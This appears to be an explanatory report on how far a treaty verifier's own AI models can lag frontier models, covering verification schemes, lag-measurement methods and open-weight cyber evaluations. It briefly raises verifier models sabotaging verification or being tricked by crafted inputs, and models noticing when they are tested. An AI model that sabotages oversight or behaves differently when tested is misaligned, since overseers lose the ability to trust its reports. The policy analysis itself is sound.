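# How far behind the frontier a verifier's own AI models can safely lag

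## What a verifier would use AI models for

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would set rules for the states and companies that build the most capable AI systems, and somebody would have to check that they comply. Arms-control experts call this verification, and the body that does it a verifier. An AI verifier would mostly check frontier models, which are the most capable models that exist at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. No states have signed such an agreement yet, but researchers have worked out in some detail what one might contain.

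The mildest rules require tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives the example of a rule that developers must measure how far a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying the model widely. Other rules would limit training. A main example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is a ceiling on the computation used in any one large training run, though the paper treats this as a rough proxy for danger. The strictest proposals would halt some research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would ban work towards more capable general-purpose models but allow safe, narrow ones. *Verifying Restrictions on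 Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how such a ban could be policed. One possible rule it describes would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set threshold on tests of AI research skill.

The verifier might be a government, an international agency or a private firm. In nuclear arms control, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks on behalf of many states. Baker and colleagues expect inspected parties to trust a neutral third party more readily, but such a body takes longer to set up and has no spies of its own. Within a single country, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for private auditors who see companies' confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

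### Too much to read

A verifier will have more material to check than people can get through. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI work as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart give figures for Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how a model behaves. The parameters alone fill about 810 gigabytes. For much of the training, each group of 128 chips processed about 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) roughly every six seconds. That is about a hundred thousand words, which would take one person most of a working day to read. A large run uses many such groups at once.

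In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) say the largest objects a verifier might examine would be gigabytes to petabytes in size. They doubt that a human assessor would learn anything from these that software had not already shown, but they think people could still understand much smaller items, such as a developer's plan for running a model.

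Human readers also remember what they read, whereas a verifier can wipe a computer after an inspection. This matters because developers guard their code and parameters closely. Harack and colleagues consider having assessors live and work in a sealed facility for years, though they think this is unworkable in most cases. Qualified readers are also scarce. The draft treaty estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, and a verifier would be hiring from that same pool. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the system, and they recommend continuous automated monitoring alongside periodic deep reviews.

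A verifier could also use AI models to make monitoring cheaper, by having them read material that people would otherwise read. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between two rival countries and finds that they can sustain it only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In Gan's worked example, that condition holds through month 18.9 of the pause, or through month 31.8 if the cost of monitoring halves. Safety research that both sides verify also lengthens the period.

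### Why the verifier would want models of its own

A verifier could get AI models from several places. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders who have access can only send it requests and receive answers. An open-weight model, such as Llama 3.1, has parameters (weights) that anyone can download, run and modify. A state-funded model is trained mainly with public money or on public computers, and its weights may or may not be open.

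Renting a closed model would be the easiest option and often the most capable one, but the companies with the strongest closed models are the ones a verifier would inspect. Brundage and colleagues argue for outside auditors because companies should not be "checking their own homework", and relying on a rented model would bring back some of that problem. The company could see every request the verifier sends and so learn what the verifier tests for. It could also change the model behind the interface or withdraw it during a dispute. Its competitors would object too, since the verifier would be sending their code to a rival's servers.

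The Oxford Martin report's plan for checking sensitive material relies on a neutral data centre, which the verifier and the inspected party build and guard together. Both sides review the software before it runs there. For the most secret work, the data centre might have no outside connection, so the verifier could not use a model over the internet. It would need a copy on the premises, which could be an open-weight model, a state-funded model whose parameters it holds, or a closed model that a company agrees to hand over.

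A verifier that wants to stay independent has to use weaker models, because the ones it can freely download usually trail the best closed models by some months. But weaker models may be easier to trust. Scher and Thiergart caution that a model capable enough for a given verification task may not be trustworthy enough to do it. Scher wants reviewing models that are good at the work, hard to trick with crafted inputs, and not trying to sabotage the verification. An older model that researchers have studied for a year may do better on resisting tricks and avoiding sabotage than on skill at the work.

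### Four jobs

The most obvious use is reading code and other records. Scher proposes that an AI system screen all the code at high-risk organisations, and perhaps their experiment logs and research documents, and report only what bears on compliance, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would learn of the breach without seeing the rest of the code. To monitor how models are used, Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. One country would write it, and the other would have to run it on all the inputs and outputs of its AI systems. It would report little more than "permitted" or "not permitted". They estimate that it would add less than 10% to the cost of running the model it monitors. They also think it could be useful even if it missed many prohibited requests, because a serious violation would take many requests and catching one would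 be enough to expose it.

Testing is harder. Under a halt, models should stop improving, so a jump in test scores would point to hidden research or hidden computing. But a low score proves little unless the tester has drawn out the most the model can do. This is called elicitation, and it can involve repeated experiments and further training of the model. Few states would let a foreign government's staff do this work on their best system. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides jointly build an "evaluations bot", an AI system that would run the experiments with direct access to the model's parameters and report only a result. According to Scher, models increasingly notice when they are being tested, and no current method can establish an upper bound on what a model can do, so a suspicious score is only a reason to investigate further.

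A developer would also submit its own material for the verifier to accept, which might include research plans, results before publication, or a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Scher notes that the nearest existing procedures, such as ethics boards for research on human subjects, work much more slowly than automated review could, and that it is hard to tell in advance where a line of research will lead. Review would become harder as AI takes over the research, because the verifier's model would be judging the work of a stronger one. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI development, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

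The fourth job is learning what to look for. A verifier that trains, runs and probes models itself finds out what a model of a given strength can do, how it goes wrong, and what its training looks like from outside the building. Harack and colleagues urge governments to build up this kind of knowledge at home, write their own test suites and keep parts of them secret. Baker and colleagues describe a similar approach for hardware, in which the verifier runs some of the same chips as the inspected party to learn how they behave under different workloads. This experience matters a lot because, as Scher points out, the field has no strong basis for predicting what a given amount of computing, data and ingenuity will produce. A verifier can test for abilities it has seen in its own models but has to guess at any others.

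### How much rests on hardware and inspection

Much of what researchers propose needs no strong model. Baker and colleagues arrange their scheme in six layers, any one of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. Three rest on hardware:

- security features inside AI chips, which would let the chips run only approved system software and keep a record of their activity;
- taps on the network between chips, which would compare the traffic with what the developer declared;
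- sensors that measure such things as power use, so that the verifier can work out how much computing took place and check it against the declared total.

The other three rest on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

Some of these checks require little intelligence, as a proposal from Scher and Thiergart shows. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to its parameters, while chips that run a finished model need only pass text in and out. For Llama 3.1, Scher and Thiergart estimate that each group of 128 chips needs about 131 gigabytes a second for training and 85 kilobytes a second for running the model, a ratio of about 1.5 million. A data centre whose cables carry very little data between groups is therefore poorly suited to training a large model, and inspectors can check the cables with site visits and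 cameras. New methods of training across slow connections narrow the gap, so Scher and Thiergart suggest a very low limit of one megabit a second.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify a research ban. Eight of them target secret projects, through methods such as whistleblowers, search warrants, interviews and sting operations, and none of the eight involves an AI model. Scher suggests automated review or classifiers for at least eight of the other twenty. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find hidden projects, and automated review the best way to watch organisations the verifier already knows about.

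Hardware can help establish that a file is genuine, but not whether its contents obey the rules. In the Oxford Martin scheme, equipment in the developer's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each piece of data, a short string that fixes the data without revealing it. The developer later brings the data to the neutral data centre, where a check against the string confirms that nobody has altered it. The verifier's tests then determine whether the data obeys the rules, and only the verdict leaves the building.

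Baker and colleagues at RAND separate the same two questions. A verifier must confirm that declared computing took place as the developer says, that no computing in known data centres is missing from the declarations, and that no large clusters of chips are hidden elsewhere. It must also decide whether the declared models, data and code meet the rules, since a developer might declare everything honestly and hope that the verifier overlooks, for example, forbidden biological data in a training set. To judge compliance, they consider human auditors, AI auditors and hard-coded tests, which are programs with every step specified beforehand. They base their technical designs on hard-coded tests, on the cautious assumption that neither kind of auditor may be available, but they admit that writing such tests can take a challenging amount of foresight.

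They also judge a regime by its weakest part, since a cheater will choose the violation least likely to be detected. Suppose a verifier has a 90% chance of finding hidden chips but only a 50% chance of spotting a forbidden method in code it holds. A developer who knows this will use the forbidden method, and the money spent on finding chips will do little to stop it. Whistleblowers could still reveal the breach, but Baker and colleagues expect that protection to weaken as AI takes over engineers' work. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 with contributing to Gemini. A project staffed mostly by AI systems would have far fewer potential witnesses.

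Most of the hardware also does not exist yet in a form that states could trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists as an advantage of hardware checks that they do not depend on an auditor's capacity to oversee a growing number of AI uses. But the expert estimates it collects for verification between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. An agreement reached sooner would rely on inspectors, informants and whatever software the verifier already had, including its AI models, so it matters how weak those models can be before the four jobs fail.

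## How a lag in months is measured and what a month is worth

People usually give the lag between two AI models in months. An eight-month lag for open-weight models means that the best of them now perform about as well as the best closed models did eight months ago.

To plan, a verifier needs to know both its lag in months and how much ability the best models gain in a month. Eight months might separate two models that read code almost equally well, or a model that usually succeeds from one that usually fails, depending on how far the frontier moved in that time.

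Researchers estimate both the lag in months and what a month is worth from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. For example, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs that the model has to fix. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it solves.

### Timing how long a match takes

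The simplest method is to time how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's score. In *How far behind are open models?*, Ihle and colleagues (2026) divide each benchmark into thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measure the time between a closed model first reaching a threshold and an open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI released its closed model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 on 20 January 2025. On several benchmarks, R1 reached thresholds that o1-preview had been the first to reach. Each of those benchmarks contributes one measurement of 4.3 months, even if R1 matched o1-preview at several thresholds on it. Ihle and colleagues collected about 110 measurements from 17 benchmarks and drew smoothed curves through them.

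The method assumes that a higher score is better, but not that a rise from 20% to 25% takes as much ability as a rise from 80% to 85%. It also assumes that every important model has been tested on every benchmark, which is not true. For each threshold, Ihle and colleagues therefore had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, judge whether some untested model would probably have crossed it first, and they discarded the measurement if so. They overruled a few of these rejections by hand. Luck also affects the result, since the first model to cross a threshold is often one that happened to score above its true level. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky early crossing and can make the gap look longer than it is.

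A benchmark also stops being useful for timing once the best models solve nearly all of it. If open-weight models still score close to zero on a new and very hard benchmark, they haven't yet matched the frontier scores being timed, so the lag can't be measured on it yet.

### Putting every model on one scale

The alternative is to give each model a single ability score, even if no two models took exactly the same tests. Exam boards face this problem when they compare students who sat different papers. Psychologists developed a statistical method for it, item response theory, which places students' abilities and questions' difficulties on one scale.

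The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which tests AI models for the US standards agency NIST, used a version of this method in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model. The formula is

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower.

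The abilities and difficulties are unknown beforehand, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain, so that a domain with many benchmarks would not dominate.

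The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1, and a 90% chance means odds of 9. Under CAISI's formula, the odds that a model solves a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities θ. A model with three times another's odds on an easy task therefore also has three times its odds on a hard one. CAISI sets the scale so that tripling the odds adds 200 points, which makes one unit of θ about 182 points.

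CAISI measures the lag by plotting ability against release date. It fits one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones, then reads off how many months earlier the American line reached a given level of ability.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in a similar way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which works with whole-benchmark scores where CAISI works with single tasks:

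score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope specific to each benchmark. α is large when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, so scores rise quickly from near 0% to near 100% as models improve, and small when the tasks range from trivial to very hard, so scores rise slowly.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The method works despite the missing scores because models tested on several benchmarks link the rest. Two models released years apart may share no useful benchmark, because the early one scores zero on the hard tests and the late one gets everything right on the easy ones. But models released between them were tested on both kinds, and the fit can use their scores to work out how much harder the new tests are.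 To strengthen these links, Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. The paper sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test. Epoch AI chose a more readable scale for the public index, which now uses 41 benchmarks. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that scale, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150.

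Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability had risen by about 0.55 of the paper's units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The fit does not use release dates, so this trend is not built into the method.

The weakness of any such scale is that it reduces capability to a single number. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-Bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A verifier that wants a model for reading code should therefore check the model's lag on coding tests as well as its overall lag, because the two can differ by months.

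### Looking back and looking forward

Suppose that a closed model reaches some score in September and an open-weight model matches it in January. The four-month gap could describe the lag in September or the lag in January. The lag in September is how long open-weight models will take to reach the September frontier, while the lag in January is how old the level is that they have just reached.

The current lag can only be measured by looking back, because nobody can know how long open-weight models will take to match the newest closed model until one of them does. A forward-looking average that left out the thresholds open-weight models have not yet matched would make the present gap look shorter than it is. Ihle and colleagues avoid this by looking back and dating each gap to the release of the open-weight model that closed it.

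The backward-looking figure is also the one a verifier needs, because the verifier must judge today's frontier models with the models it can get today, and this figure measures how many months of progress lie between them. The forward-looking figure is useful for planning. If a developer handed over sealed records now, the verifier could use it to estimate how long it would have to wait for a model as strong as the one that produced them.

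When a new open-weight model crosses several score thresholds at once, the method Ihle and colleagues use can record a different lag for each. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, CAISI recorded 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. If that score entered their data, the highest thresholds it crossed would show a gap of about five months, because closed models first reached them in November 2025. Lower thresholds, which closed models crossed in the summer or autumn of 2025, would show eight or nine months. For a verifier that has just downloaded V4 Pro, five months better describes its current lag on this test, while the longer figures describe its position before the download. An average over all thresholds falls between the two, which is one of several reasons why estimates for 2026 range from four months, in Epoch AI's comparison on the ECI, to between eight and ten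 months, on the private benchmarks that Ihle and colleagues used.

### From months to odds

A lag can stay the same while the difference in ability grows. The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on the ECI, on 20 April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had come out five months earlier. The strongest closed model on the ECI was then GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.7. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4. Kimi's lag was still five months, because it is counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, but its distance to the frontier had grown from about 6 points to about 8. These figures are approximate, since Epoch AI's ranges for the scores are several points wide, but every new frontier release has the same effect.

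CAISI's scale is the most convenient for interpreting such a distance, because every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5 has about 12.5 times the odds of success on any given task (3^(460/200)). If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and V4 Pro's are 0.08, or about a 7% chance. Each score has a margin of 28 points either way, so the ratio is between about 10 and 16.

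CAISI judged that V4 Pro performs similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. GPT-5.5 followed about 8.5 months later, on 23 April 2026. If GPT-5 would also have scored about 800, the frontier rose 460 points in that time, or roughly 54 points a month. At that rate it gains about 650 points a year, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 35. If the frontier model solves a task half the time, a model a year behind would solve it about 3% of the time.

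| Frontier model's chance on a task | Chance for a model 8.5 months behind | Chance for a model a year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 74% |
| 90% | 42% | 20% |
| 50% | 7% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.3% |

In the top row, where the tasks are trivial for the frontier model, a verifier's model that is a year behind still succeeds about three times out of four, and running it several times or checking its work may raise that rate. The lag lowers the success rate most on tasks near the limit of what the frontier model can do.

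This estimate is rough because it uses only two scores, and adding a third shows that the rate varies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and CAISI scored it at 999. The frontier gained about 33 points a month from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, and about 100 a month from Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5. If the slower rate held for a year, the odds would differ about ninefold instead of 35-fold. The frontier advances in jumps, so a rate measured from just before a big jump to just after it will be too high. A verifier could reasonably plan for a one-year lag to change the odds by a factor of between ten and several tens.

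Scores on a single benchmark can make the difference look smaller. On CAISI's hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro 32%, which is only about a fivefold difference in the odds of success. One reason is that both models solve the easiest tasks and fail the hardest, so their average scores are closer together than their chances of solving a task of medium difficulty.

There is no such simple rule for the ECI. GPT-5 scores 150.0 and GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, or about one point a month, but a point corresponds to a larger change in score on some benchmarks than on others. Epoch AI therefore publishes a curve for each benchmark that shows the score to expect from a model with a given ECI. A verifier could look up the curves for the benchmarks closest to its own work.

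### From months to length of task

Odds are precise, but it is hard to tell from them what kind of work a lagging model can no longer do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability in human working time. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take. METR then has each AI model try every task six times and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

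The time is how long a person needs for the task, and an AI model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate is also an average over different tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons are closely related to CAISI's scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR's method is a form of item response theory in which human time stands in for difficulty. In their baseline version of the formula, each doubling of a model's time horizon multiplies its odds of success on tasks of any given length by the same factor. Time horizons also track the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale explained about 85% of the variation in the logarithm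 of the time horizon.

METR found that time horizons grow exponentially, so a single number, the doubling time, describes the trend. If the doubling time is d months, a model that lags by L months has a time horizon shorter by a factor of

2^(L/d)

Choosing d is difficult because estimates of the doubling time vary. METR's original estimate, for models from 2019 to 2025, was about seven months. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026, that long-run figure did not change, but the doubling time was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. By October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data gave about 129 days since 2023, or a little over four months, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest estimate, 3.6 months. Ho and colleagues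 use a different measure, but their 0.55 units a year translate into time horizons that grow 7.6-fold a year, or double about every four months.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times shorter | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4 times | 4.7 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 8 times | 10 times |
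| 18 months | 5.9 times | 23 times | 32 times |

Real models fit the right-hand side of the table. METR puts the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, at about one hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released a little over eleven months later, has a time horizon of about twelve hours on METR's corrected figures. A verifier that used a model like the first to check the work of the second would be relying on a model that succeeds on about half of one-hour tasks to check one that succeeds on about half of twelve-hour tasks.

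Time horizons are uncertain, but many of the errors cancel when one horizon is divided by another. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every time horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Errors that affect only the newest models do not cancel. METR (2026) found a mistake in its fitting method in early 2026, and fixing it shortened recent models' time horizons by up to 20% while changing older ones less.

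Equal multiples of the time horizon may also reflect unequal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. A model therefore needs much less extra ability to go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's better models are well past that range, but there may be similar ranges at longer horizons, and few tasks are long enough to show them. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and the best models have reached that level. Of the 31 tasks in its January set that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest.

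The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, whereas most real work is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, they would not affect the conversion from a lag to a multiple. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation predicts. On messy work, a year's lag may therefore correspond to a smaller multiple than the table suggests. A verifier does both kinds of work, since running a fixed test suite is close to METR's tasks and judging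 a research plan is much closer to the companies' internal work.

### When progress speeds up

The table's columns differ so much because the size of a one-month lag depends on how much the frontier improves in that month. If progress gets faster, the same lag in months becomes a larger difference in ability.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range around that estimate as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI probably caused much of the speed-up but has no decisive evidence. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning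 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

When progress speeds up, the gap that a given lag represents grows by more than the speed-up itself. If a lag used to mean an F-fold difference in task length or in odds, and progress becomes r times as fast, the same lag means an F^r-fold difference. At the old doubling time of seven months, a model a year behind has a time horizon 3.3 times shorter. With progress 1.9 times as fast, its time horizon is about 9.6 times shorter. At the ends of the range, speed-ups of 1.3 and 3, it is about 5 and 35 times shorter.

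The change takes as long as the lag to show its full effect, because the difference between a verifier's models and the frontier depends on the progress made during the lag. Suppose time horizons had been doubling every seven months and then began to double every three and a half. Six months later, a verifier a year behind would face a sixfold difference, because the past year would contain six months of slow progress and six of fast progress. After another six months, the difference would be nearly elevenfold. A verifier four months behind would see the full effect after four months, but its difference would grow only from 1.5-fold to 2.2-fold. Each verifier would have to halve its lag to keep the difference the same as before.

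The pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a commentary on METR's January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were using a sizable share of their computing for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts at tasks. The doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report for November, 3.6 months, is still about half the old seven months.

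An agreement that halted progress would have the opposite effect. If the best closed models stopped improving, the lag of a verifier that kept running the same open-weight model would still grow by a month every month, because it is counted from the date when closed models first reached that model's level. Yet the difference in ability would stay the same, or shrink if the agreement allowed open-weight models to catch up to the frozen level. During a halt, a verifier would learn more from tracking the difference in points or task length than from counting months.

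## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates of the lag published since late 2025 range from about two to ten months. Bias and error explain some of that spread. The rest reflects real variation in the lag, which depends on the skill tested and on how recently somebody released a strong open-weight model.

### General ability

The lag used to be longer. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated it at about a year. Consistent with that, Epoch AI later calculated that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V2 had matched OpenAI's GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4 came out. The gap closed briefly in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version scored level with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model then available. It reopened seven weeks later, when OpenAI released o1-mini.

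In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), and by 7 points on the ECI. For January to May 2026, it found a gap of four months and 8 points. The difference is too small to show that the gap widened, and Epoch AI had also changed its method. The October figure measures how long open-weight models took to reach each level of ability. For the May figure, Epoch AI calculated for each day how long ago the frontier had first reached the best open-weight model's level, so the figure also includes the time spent waiting for the next release.

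Both analyses leniently treat an open-weight model as having caught up once its score is statistically hard to tell apart from the closed model's, so DeepSeek-V2 counts as matching GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126. In May, Epoch AI refitted the index many times on resampled data, and an open-weight model had to beat the closed one in at least 5% of the refits to count as caught up. If Epoch AI had required a strictly higher score, its estimated lag would have been six months instead of four.

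CAISI estimates longer lags. Its tests in April 2026 put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. The next leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates its overall ability on par with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the results for GLM-5.2 include no test of abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had trailed badly. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change of tests.

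The longest estimates come from *How far behind are open models?*, in which Ihle and colleagues use the method of timing score thresholds described in the previous section. They report that open models lag by four to six months on nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can see, and by eight to ten months on eight private ones. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets have no benchmarks in common, so the trend is less likely to be a result of which tests they chose.

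The most recent general estimate comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, who used the Progress Index, a scale that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka took the day its weights became public and looked back to the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. The results for leading models are between two and six months:

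- Llama 3.1's largest version was 71 days behind in July 2024.
- DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.
- Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.
- Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026.
- Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026.

These figures show no steady trend. By their measure, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one. A verifier that could not use a Chinese model, perhaps because one party to the agreement would not accept its verdicts, would therefore lag the frontier by about six months, rather than the three months possible with the strongest open-weight model.

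The lag can differ by skill. In one Epoch AI test, models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trail by about seven months. If the rise was steady, seven months corresponds to about 36 percentage points.

### Hacking and other long tasks

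Governments have tested AI models' hacking ability more thoroughly than most other skills. These tests are also some of the best evidence of how well models handle long tasks, because a simulated attack requires a model to carry out a plan over dozens of steps.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published its first comparison of this kind, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and uses two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as a closed model from five months earlier. CAISI found a similar gap for GLM-5.2, rating its hacking ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic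 released a little over four months before GLM-5.2.

The other kind of test is a simulated attack on a company network. In "The Last Ones", the one UK AISI describes most fully, a model has to complete 32 steps in order across about 20 computers, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for hacking at release. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence than results on the narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks. UK AISI also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks the skill for one step or because it loses track of a long plan.

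UK AISI's overall figure is four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This may still be consistent with the widening gap that Ihle and colleagues found, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro matched date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and it warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. In October, Epoch AI put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a version of its index built from hacking tests. The scales differ, so this doesn't prove that the lag has grown again, but it evidently hadn't kept shrinking. GLM-5.3 is still a capable attacker. Epoch AI found that it could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before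 users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

Kimi K3 came out between those two measurements, and the British and American institutes tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) relies mainly on two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the top American models averaged 76.2%. The strongest models achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 achieved it for none.

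On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

These results put K3 roughly three to six months behind closed models at the end of July, when Moonshot had promised to release its weights. This is our own conversion, as the two institutes did not express the results in months. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had placed level with a closed model from February 2026. It did worse on ExploitBench than GPT-5.5, a closed model from April that scored 41% in CAISI's July report. The estimate is approximate because that report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21% on the same benchmark, so the two sets of scores don't line up exactly.

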